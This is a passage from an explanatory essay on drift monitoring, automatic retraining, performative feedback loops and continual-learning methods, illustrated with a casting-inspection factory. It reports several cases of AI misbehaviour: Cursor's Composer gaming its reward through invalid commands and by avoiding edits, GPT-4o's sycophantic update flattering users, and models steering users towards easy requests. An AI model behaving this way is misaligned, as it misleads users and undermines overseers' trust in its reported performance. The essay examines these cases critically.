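Performance degraded in 91% of the pairs, although the researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that were poor to begin with. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year of accurate predictions, but a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In some cases the typical error hardly rose but the spread of errors widened, which an average would not show.

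Snowflake reads too much into the 91% when it concludes that for most models decay is only a matter of time. The figure includes gradual decline as well as collapse. The 128 results are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets concern either airports or shares. None of the datasets contains images.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency-department records from 2016 and 2017 and applied it to the following six years. Retraining every six months raised the model's average AUROC slightly, from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further improvement (0.892). But the model's error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need each day rose from 0.04 in the training data to an average of 7.42. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay high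 while the predicted totals are badly wrong, and a team that monitored only AUROC would have seen little reason to act.

### An automatic release, step by step

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 castings a day and wants to automate the whole sequence. It could work like this:

1. A monitor compares this week's photographs with those on which the current version trained.
2. If the difference exceeds a threshold, a program trains a new version on recent data.
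3. At the release gate, the program tests both versions on the same recently labelled castings and stops if the new one isn't better.
4. The new version judges a small share of castings while the current one judges the rest.
5. If the new version's live figures leave an agreed range, the program sends all castings back to the old version. Otherwise it increases the share until the new version judges them all.

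For step 1, the population stability index (PSI) is a common measure. The program divides a quantity, such as the brightness of a photograph, into ranges and compares the share of photographs in each range now, *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, with the share in the training data, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>:

PSI = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) ln (*q*<sub>*i*</sub> / *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

If nothing has changed, the PSI is zero. Suppose each of four brightness ranges held 25% of the training photographs, and after the change of camera they hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from darkest to brightest. The PSI is then about 0.23. Many teams treat anything above 0.25 as a large change and others use 0.2, but neither threshold is derived from the data. The same photographs would start a retraining run at a company that uses 0.2 but not at one that uses 0.25.

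A schedule, a fall in measured accuracy, or the arrival of enough new labels can also trigger retraining. Snowflake says many teams combine a schedule with one or two of these. It also warns that a drift alarm doesn't prove the model needs replacing, and Vela and colleagues found that some models lost almost no accuracy on drifting data. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, or at most to train a candidate replacement.

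Step 2 requires choosing how far back the training data should go, which is easy to overlook. Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on a full year of weather data and on three months of it, and the three-month version had larger and more seasonal errors. A longer history covers more conditions but includes more outdated examples. After the customer's new rule on scratches, the program should discard or relabel everything older than the rule, but it can do this only if someone records the date of the change.

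At the release gate, the informative cases are those on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the inspector has labelled 2,000 recent castings, the versions disagree on 60 of them, and the new one is right on 38. If the versions were equally good, the new one would have a lead at least this large by chance about 3% of the time. People have to decide whether that is convincing enough. A factory that retrained every night and released any version with such a lead would install about ten versions a year that were no better than the ones they replaced, and small errors could build up over many releases. Only about 40 of the 2,000 castings would be defective, so the team would probably want to set a separate minimum for the share of defects caught.

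*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an industrial example of the limited release, in which an agent adjusts the strategy of recommendation systems. Each round of changes is tested on 10% of live traffic against a control group of the same size. At the factory, 10% would be 1,000 castings a day. If the current version rejects 2% of castings, an equally good new version should reject about 20 a day, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A rule that cancels the release above 33 rejections in a day would stop a good version by chance about once a year.

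That rule would quickly catch a version that rejects half the castings because the new camera saves its files differently, but not one that misses more cracks. If the share of defects caught fell from 95% to 90%, the new version would reject one fewer casting per day, and no automatic limit could distinguish that from chance.

Agents can now operate this sequence, at least in a simulation. Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane changed the inputs to a sensor-fault model partway through a test. Their monitor detected the change without delay or false alarms, and the system could then retrain, compare versions, redeploy or roll back, with one checkpoint for human approval. The researchers had introduced the change themselves, which makes detection much easier than in a factory where nobody knows when a change, such as a fading lamp, began.

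### Late labels and missing labels

Steps 3 and 5 need correct answers for recent castings, but for many models these answers come late. Snowflake's example is a model that predicts whether a customer will leave within 90 days, which nobody can fully score until the 90 days are over. If the factory relied on customers to report leaking pumps and the reports took that long, it would ship 900,000 castings before the first complete results came in.

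The sensible compromise is for a drift alarm to trigger labelling instead of retraining. The inspector could judge 200 random castings in under two hours, and if the new camera had made the model much less accurate, the results would show it the same day. But the sample would contain only about four defective castings, so she would need to judge many more castings to detect a modest rise in missed cracks.

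Other labels never arrive, for example when the inspector examines only the castings that the model rejects. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 castings are defective, and that the model catches 1,600 of these and wrongly rejects 1,000 sound ones. The inspector's records will cover only the 2,600 rejected castings, so they will include no defects that the model missed. The detection rate calculated from these records will be 100%, when the true rate is 80%. The other 400 defective castings will have gone to customers. If the retraining program labels accepted castings as sound, those 400 will enter the training data with the wrong label, as a model's mistakes do in self-training.

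The usual remedy is to inspect a random sample of the accepted castings. A 1% sample would be 974 castings, which would take about eight hours to inspect and include about four of the 400 missed defects. Because each of these castings had a 1% chance of inspection, the program counts it 100 times. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), production systems that learn from their own decisions make the same kind of correction, which requires them to record the probability of every action. The estimate of missed defects is rough, because the inspector could easily find two or six by chance, which would put the total at 200 or 600.

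Letting the model label the accepted castings can distort the data more subtly. Suppose 100 borderline castings each have a 30% chance of being defective. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels them all sound, and its successor learns that such castings are never defective. If the model instead labelled each one "defective" with a probability of 30%, many individual labels would be wrong, but the overall share of defects would be about right. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies this problem in image classification and language modelling. It reports that retraining on a model's outputs can make the model more useful while amplifying its biases, and that models which behave more as if they were sampling labels in this way tend to be more stable.

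### When predictions change the outcome

So far the model has affected only which answers people record. It can also affect what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define the loss that matters for such a model as

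PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z* ~ *D*(*θ*)</sub> [ *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) ]

Here *Z* is an example together with its outcome, *ℓ* is the loss on *Z*, and *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of *Z* that results from using a model with weights *θ*. In ordinary training *D* is fixed, but in this setting every new version of the model changes the data it will be judged on.

This calculation, adapted from their simplest example but with invented numbers, illustrates the effect of retraining. Suppose that 70% of a group of risky applicants would default if the predictions had no effect, and that the default rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point the prediction is above 50%. The first model predicts 70%, the bank raises its interest rates, and 75% default. The bank retrains, the next model predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at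 about 76.7%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. A drift monitor would raise no alarm there, even though the model has caused several borrowers in every hundred to default. The stable model also does not have the lowest possible loss. Under squared error, the lowest-loss model in this example would predict 90% and cause 80% to default, because outcomes become easier to predict as they approach certainty. A search program that minimised PR(*θ*) would therefore harm borrowers while working as designed.

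Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the loss function has a suitable shape, and that it can fail to if any of their conditions is missing. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition on shape, so the proof is of limited use for most models that companies would want to retrain automatically.

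In medicine the effect is often reversed, because doctors act to prevent the outcome a model predicts. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of dying, doctors treat them urgently, and only 30% die. The model now seems to overestimate the risk twofold. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. An automatic trigger based on accuracy would start retraining because the model had helped, and the new version would learn that these patients face a moderate risk. Doctors who trusted it might then treat later patients like these less urgently.

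In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. Performance fell severely after retraining, even when doctors used the model fairly little and its predictions were only moderately helpful. One model could also spoil the data for another. As the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains, a model that helps prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a model trained on later records to predict death learns from relationships that the first model has changed.

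Vaid and colleagues had to assume how doctors would respond, so the size of the decline in a real hospital is uncertain. Their result doesn't contradict the admissions study, in which retraining helped slightly, because that study ran its model on old records, where predictions couldn't influence patients and create feedback. Tests on stored data can therefore make automatic retraining look safer than it is. A factory can guard against feedback by sending a random sample of castings to inspection whatever the model predicts, but a hospital can't leave a random sample of high-risk patients untreated.

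### Training on live users every few hours

Some products get their feedback almost at once, because users respond to every output. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on these responses. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the method for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

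0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model gains by showing suggestions only when users are at least 25% likely to accept them. People chose the 25%, which expresses how much distraction a useful suggestion is worth.

The training method works only with user responses to the version it is updating, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can calculate the next change. In 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

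In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had extended this approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle takes about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version, and Cursor releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself without publishing margins of error.

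Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so on tasks it was likely to fail, the agent could avoid the penalty by issuing one. Training made such commands more common until Cursor started counting them as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell steeply until staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

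Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done, but only if the reward captures what users want. In both of these cases it didn't, and people had to find out why and rewrite it. People therefore still iterate on the reward, even though software now updates the weights.

Other companies have been more cautious. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications for a video service, where celebrity names and specific numbers attract many more clicks. The developers experimented with reinforcement learning but did not deploy it, because a model rewarded for clicks could learn to insert such details whether or not they were true. Instead, they use the click data to choose among finished texts.

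Live comparisons can also mislead because users also adapt. If programmers discover that an agent fails at large changes and stop asking for them, its success rate rises even though the agent has not improved. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) identifies this as another route to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by leading users towards requests it handles well. Conversely, a better model's new abilities may not show in the results until users discover them.

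### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is the best-documented case of user feedback making a release worse. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, many of them for personal advice.

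OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. Memory also contributed in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

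The update went through an elaborate review. It generally did well on automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

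OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a step informally called a "vibe check". Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. Some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

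The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to win approval was likely to do well on a test of approval, however many users took part. An automatic release gate using the same measures would have let the same update through sooner.

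OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Keeping an old version ready limited the damage to a few days, but people made the decision to restore it.

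OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is people's impressions and the A/B results are good, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The new tests can run automatically, but OpenAI could write them only after people had noticed the fault, and it expects that some future faults will also be found only once a model is in use.

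## Learning in use without losing earlier skills

Cursor and OpenAI use feedback from users to build new versions of their models, but the weights of each released version stay fixed. A model that changed its own weights during use would also have to retain its earlier skills, which neural networks do poorly. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large ones.

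### How new training damages an old skill

Even a model with two weights can forget. Suppose a simple program gives each casting a defect score:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (dark line) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (straight line)

Each input is 1 if the photograph shows such a line and 0 if it doesn't. At first the factory makes only pump castings, on which every dark line is a jagged crack. A crack should score 1, so training sets *w*<sub>1</sub> to 1. It leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> at 0 because none of the lines is straight.

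The factory then adds valve castings, which have a harmless, straight, dark seam from the mould. The model scores the seam 1, but the correct score is 0. If the team trains only on valve castings with squared error as the loss, the slope is the same for both weights, so training lowers both by the same amount until they add up to zero, at *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −0.5. Seams now score 0, but a crack in a pump casting scores only 0.5. This happens because the scores for both products depend on *w*<sub>1</sub>, and the valve photographs contain no information about how to score pump castings.

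The model could have handled both products, since *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1 would have scored cracks and seams correctly. But training on valves alone did not favor those weights.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) shows the same effect in a robot controlled by a large network. The robot learned to make one kind of sandwich after another. Right after training on steak, it completed all four steps of a steak sandwich. After one more task it left out the steak, and after four more it couldn't complete any of the steps. Forgetting can also happen quickly. *Frozen in Time* (2026) reports that a physics model's errors on sound-scattering problems rose to between 4.6 and 14.6 times their previous level within five epochs of training on something else.

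Researchers often measure forgetting by backward transfer, which Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, define as

BWT = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ<sub>*τ*<*T*</sub> ( *a*<sub>*T*,*τ*</sub> − *a*<sub>*τ*,*τ*</sub> )

Here *a*<sub>*τ*,*τ*</sub> is the model's accuracy on task *τ* just after learning it, and *a*<sub>*T*,*τ*</sub> is its accuracy on that task after learning all *T* tasks. If a casting model scored 95% on pumps and 94% on valves just after learning each, but 80% and 90% after learning a third product, its backward transfer is −9.5 points.

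Limiting how much the weights change can help preserve earlier skills, but the model then also learns less. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, or adaptability. Too much stability can be harmful even when the new material is not hard to learn. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compared an agent that kept revising one model of a changing business system with an agent that started again after every change. The agent that kept its old model predicted better on average, by 3.5 to 9.7 points depending on the language model. After the last change, however, it predicted worse with all three language models because it still applied a rule that no longer held.

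### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. If even a few of the photographs show cracked pump castings, only *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1 make the loss zero, and training moves the weights towards those values.

Mixing a small share of old data into new training can be enough to preserve earlier skills. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a language model that had been trained on repeated solutions lost an extra 13.1 points after further training on other material. When the researchers filled 6.25% of each batch with the model's earlier training texts, the extra loss was 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. They did not try this in their harsher tests. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) likewise found that replaying old data nearly eliminated forgetting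 in a model with two billion weights, but it tested only two training orders.

Replay at 6.25% adds about 7% to the computation needed for a given amount of new data. A factory can easily store old examples, since 1,000 photographs at two megabytes each take up only two gigabytes. But a hospital may not be allowed to keep old records, and some devices have no room for old data. Old examples can also become outdated, like the labels made before the customer's new rule on scratches.

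Generative replay uses a model to generate imitations of earlier examples instead of storing the originals. In the sandwich experiment, it worked about as well as replaying stored examples, and the robot could still make its first sandwich four tasks later. Both methods lost some precision, and in some trials the fried egg slipped out of the robot's hand.

### Recovering old data from the weights at Bosch

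Janetzky and his co-authors proposed a way to replay earlier training data without having stored it. Their method, ReCL, relies on the fact that in certain networks, after enough training, the weights *θ* come close to a weighted sum of the gradients that the training examples produce.

*θ* ≈ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> ∇<sub>*θ*</sub>Φ(*θ*; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Φ is the network's output, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a training example and *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the size of its contribution. The program starts with random images and adjusts them, along with the *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>, until the sum is close to the actual weights. The images then resemble the old training data, and the program mixes them with the new data. The method needs an extra round of optimisation for every new task and has six hyperparameters of its own.

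The 2024 experiments used small networks and standard datasets of small images. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) extended the work to manufacturing. They tested ReCL on predictive maintenance, using internal Bosch data from a high-volume precision-machining process, then on streaming data from machines. They report large gains throughout and argue that factories often can't store their past data because of its volume, data-governance rules or system limits.

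This evidence is useful because real machine data change in ways that artificial benchmarks don't. It supports adding ReCL to other continual-learning methods, but it doesn't show that a factory can leave a model to learn unattended. A factory that can keep its data should compare ReCL with ordinary retraining on all of it. If governance rules forbid keeping old records, reconstructing those records from the model's weights may also break the rules.

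### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no old examples. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

*L*(*w*) = *L*<sub>new</sub>(*w*) + (*λ*/2) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>\*)²

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub>\* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The Fisher information *F*<sub>*i*</sub> estimates how important weight *i* is to the old task. To calculate it, the program takes the slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages the squares over the old data.

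On pump castings, changing *w*<sub>1</sub> alters the scores but changing *w*<sub>2</sub> does not, so *F*<sub>1</sub> is positive and *F*<sub>2</sub> is zero. Training on valves can therefore move *w*<sub>2</sub> freely, and it ends at *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1, the solution that suits both products.

EWC can't help when the tasks compete for the same weight. If the model had only *w*<sub>1</sub>, with *F*<sub>1</sub> = 1, training would end at *w*<sub>1</sub> = *λ*/(2 + *λ*). With *λ* = 18, cracks would still score 0.9, but so would harmless seams. With *λ* = 0.2, both would score 0.09. A person or a search program has to choose *λ*, and no value would work for both products.

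The method needs one pass through the old data before anyone deletes them, and it stores two extra numbers for every weight, or 16 billion for a model with eight billion weights. It also uses up the model's capacity, because each new task leaves fewer weights free to change. Janetzky and colleagues note that penalties of this kind typically interfere with new learning. For data in tables, *CLeAN* (2026) found that results depend heavily on how the program rescales the columns.

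### Adding separate adapters

The third approach keeps the old weights fixed and adds separate weights for each new task. A low-rank adapter, the pair of thin tables described earlier, holds about 0.4% as many weights as the large table it corrects. A factory with 25 products could train an adapter for each one with about 10% more storage, and training on valves couldn't damage pump inspection.

However, the system has to pick the right adapter for each casting, and what it learns about cracks in valves doesn't improve its inspection of pumps. Adapters also have limited capacity. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

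A developer can avoid choosing among adapters by merging each one into the main weights, but later adapters can then interfere with earlier ones. The next experiment measured how much they interfere.

### Writing twenty facts into a language model

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They added 20 facts one at a time, each time training an adapter on the fact and merging it into the model. Then they asked new questions about the first 19, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

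When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of these questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Variety mattered mainly in the training on later facts. After training on ten more facts, the model's accuracy on an earlier one was about 8–9% if the later training was repetitive and 44–48% if it was varied. How the model had learned the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

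Keeping the adapters separate but all active, and training them to use different directions in the network, didn't clearly help. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it.

Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after repetitive training but still gave the original sentence a much higher probability than before it learned the fact. The median case kept 69% of the increase in log-probability. So part of the problem may be that the model can't use what its weights still contain. That leaves some hope of recovering the knowledge, but a factory inspection model is of little use if it can't apply what it has learned about cracks.

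A system meant to learn at work for months would need to learn far more than twenty facts. The model was small, and later work may do better, but a 46% success rate after 20 careful updates is far below what an employer would accept.

### Does a model forget less when it learns from its own answers?

Several research groups reported in 2025 and 2026 that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source. A plausible reason is that the model already gives its own answers fairly high probability, so training doesn't have to change the weights as much.

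Self-distillation extends the idea to tasks that have example answers but no automatic checker. One copy of the model, the teacher, has an example answer in its prompt, while another copy, the student, answers without it. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's own answer.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that learning from its own answers is the main reason a model keeps its earlier skills. They repeated several of the earlier comparisons with different hyperparameters for supervised fine-tuning. On a test of calling software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced accuracy on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on the old ones. In another comparison, with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, gentler supervised fine-tuning matched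 reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it also caused severe forgetting when the researchers chose settings only for the new task.

O'Neill and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. With their distillation methods, students that learned from their own answers still got 27–31% of earlier questions right, compared with 13% for students that learned from the teacher's. But ordinary supervised training on varied examples did better than either, at 46%.

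Joshi and colleagues advise choosing settings by adding the gain on the new task to the gain or loss on old ones. By that measure, the gentler settings in the tool-calling test were 8.2 points better. A search program can choose settings this way without human help, and testing only a small sample of old abilities was usually enough. If the result holds for larger models and longer sequences of tasks, much forgetting is a tuning problem that software can solve. However, software can protect only the abilities that somebody has thought to test. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025, for example, did not include sycophancy.

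Other evidence also suggests that forgetting isn't inevitable. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trained eight language models further on clinical text and then merged weights from different versions. All eight matched or exceeded the original models' average on general German-language tests. An average can hide losses on particular tests, but this result is very different from the sandwich robot's collapse.

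### Models that change while they read

In test-time training, a program adjusts a model's weights by training it on the input it is processing. Given a long manual, for example, the program trains the model for a few steps to predict the manual's text, then uses the changed weights to answer questions. Restoring the old weights afterwards prevents lasting forgetting, but it also erases what the model learned from the manual.

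Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, puts the change in a separate memory network and leaves the core model frozen. The memory learns to link a key *k*, such as "straight line on a valve", with a value *v*, such as "harmless seam". Its error is ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖², where *M* is the memory network. After each piece of text, the program updates the memory's weights:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = *β* *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *η* × (slope of the error)

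*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − *α*) *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *S*<sub>*t*</sub>

A surprising input produces a large error and therefore a large change. *S* carries part of that change into later steps, and *α* makes old content fade. If *α* stayed at 0.01, a link that nothing refreshed would shrink to about 37% of its strength after 100 steps. During its original training, the model learns how to set these rates for each input, so engineers don't have to.

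The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored above 90% on questions that require combining facts scattered through a million tokens of text. However, each user or session needs its own memory weights, which makes it harder for a service to save money in the usual way, by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights.

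Nested Learning, a later proposal from the same researchers, has parts of the model change at different speeds. In Hope, a design that tests this idea, some blocks of weights update after short stretches of text and others after much longer ones. The fast blocks pick up new material, and the slow blocks are supposed to retain lasting knowledge. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, from texts in its context. An ordinary model lost most of its ability to translate Manchu once Kalamang was added, while a model with three levels of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

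The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers also added the slow and fast blocks to an existing Llama model with eight billion. The designers ran these demonstrations themselves, on models far smaller than commercial ones. They tested long texts and short sequences of tasks, which gives little evidence of how a model would perform over a year of work.

### Writing its own lessons, or changing a few memory slots

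SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, has a model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the original model for writing training data that leads to correct answers.

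A model with seven billion weights reached 33.5% accuracy after training on the passage alone, 39.7% after training on implications it wrote before reinforcement learning, and 47.0% after training on those it wrote afterwards. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples work better than repetition. SEAL automates the writing of training material, but each trial took 30 to 45 seconds of computing, someone had to supply the test questions, and the model still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

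Later that year, researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, described sparse memory updates, which deal with forgetting directly. The model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few for each word. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact uses much more heavily than ordinary text does. After a 1.3-billion-weight model learned a set of new facts, its F1 score on an older set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with adapters and 11% with sparse updates, although it learned the new facts equally well. Developers have to build the slots into the model beforehand. The test also covered facts, which are easier to keep in separate slots than a skill such as judging scratches.

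### Notes and context instead of new weights

A system can also keep its weights fixed and learn only through its context and external memory, as most current products do. A coding agent rereads a file of instructions at the start of each session. Retrieval systems search a database and put the relevant passages into the prompt. When the context fills up, the coding agent summarizes hours of work in a few thousand tokens.

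Bosch uses such a system on an active production line. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers maintenance questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that the plant keeps extending. In eight months it gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag. A dashboard shows which stations' records are missing from the graph, and the plant's IT team decides which to add first. The system gains knowledge without risking catastrophic forgetting in its weights, but people still manage what it learns.

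*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The evidence supports this for facts. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the unmodified model's prompt, the model answered 91% of the questions correctly under lenient grading. The 46% score for facts in the weights came from stricter grading, so the true gap is smaller than these scores suggest, but prompting also took far fewer resources than training. Kang (2025) goes further in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, claiming that a model can retain a series of tasks through its context alone.

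Forgetting can also happen inside a context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) derives mathematically how examples of one task shift the model's answers on another. A longer context reduces the interference from random variation, but not the interference from differences between the tasks. The theory also predicts that later tasks cause more forgetting if they resemble earlier ones, which would be a problem for a factory whose castings all look alike. The Manchu experiment found this kind of interference in practice.

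Direct comparisons between updating weights and learning from notes or context are still rare. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from a stream of scenarios, each of which they could try only once. Agents whose weights were updated with replay forgot less and did better on later scenarios than agents that learned in context. The study tested a single adversarial task, so it shows only that updating weights sometimes works better than notes and context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, some of which change weights, and found no overall winner. Distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

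Reading notes also takes computation. If an inspection model had to read 100,000 tokens of notes for each of 10,000 castings a day, it would process a billion tokens daily, unless the provider could save and reuse most of that work. Once training has put the same knowledge into the weights, using it takes no extra computation. Notes are the better choice for a rule that changes next month, because the inspector can edit them. A visual skill that the factory will need for years is a better candidate for the weights.

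The two kinds of learning may also help each other. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chan presented tests of the idea that a model which can work out its task from context will update its weights more selectively. For example, if the prompt makes clear that a photograph shows a valve, the model may need to change only the weights it uses for valves and can leave those that detect cracks in pumps as they are. This is still a hypothesis about how to reduce forgetting, though a promising one.

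### What companies have released

Some products for narrow tasks can learn from new examples. In December 2025, MVTec (2025) advertised a continual-learning feature for its industrial inspection software, saying that customers can retrain a classifier for a new supplier's material or a new type of defect with typically five to ten images, and that the method resists catastrophic forgetting. These are a vendor's claims, and a person still has to supply the images and start the retraining. Still, no general solution exists yet, so a product like this is more useful to the casting factory.

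Cursor's Composer comes closest to learning in use among language models, but each update is a separate version, so this is very fast automatic retraining. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with low-rank adapters, but each adaptation is also a one-off change, and the customer has to start it.

No leading developer appears to have released a general model whose weights are updated continuously as it learns from its users. In January 2026 Transformer reported that frontier models' weights are frozen after deployment, and in August Patel was still waiting for continual learning. The laboratories' public claims are about what they expect to achieve. Amodei and Douglas have made optimistic forecasts, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has mentioned that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans.

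Forgetting is only one reason for their caution. Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest drawback of updating a model is losing earlier test results and approvals, not the computing expense. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects continual learning to be used first where a company can calculate an update separately and share it among many users, or where a business pays for its own copy of a model, trained continually on its code and internal documents. Fewer people would try to corrupt such a copy, and the business could keep the previous week's weights in case the new ones were worse.

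## Testing a model that keeps changing

A business that keeps last week's weights can go back to them, but only if it notices that this week's are worse. Suppose the factory's casting model catches 97 of 100 defective castings in a test, and an update then changes its weights. The 97% score describes only the old version, but the team can test the new version on the same 100 labelled castings. A change to the model's settings, instructions or stored notes also makes the old score out of date, since any of these can change its answers.

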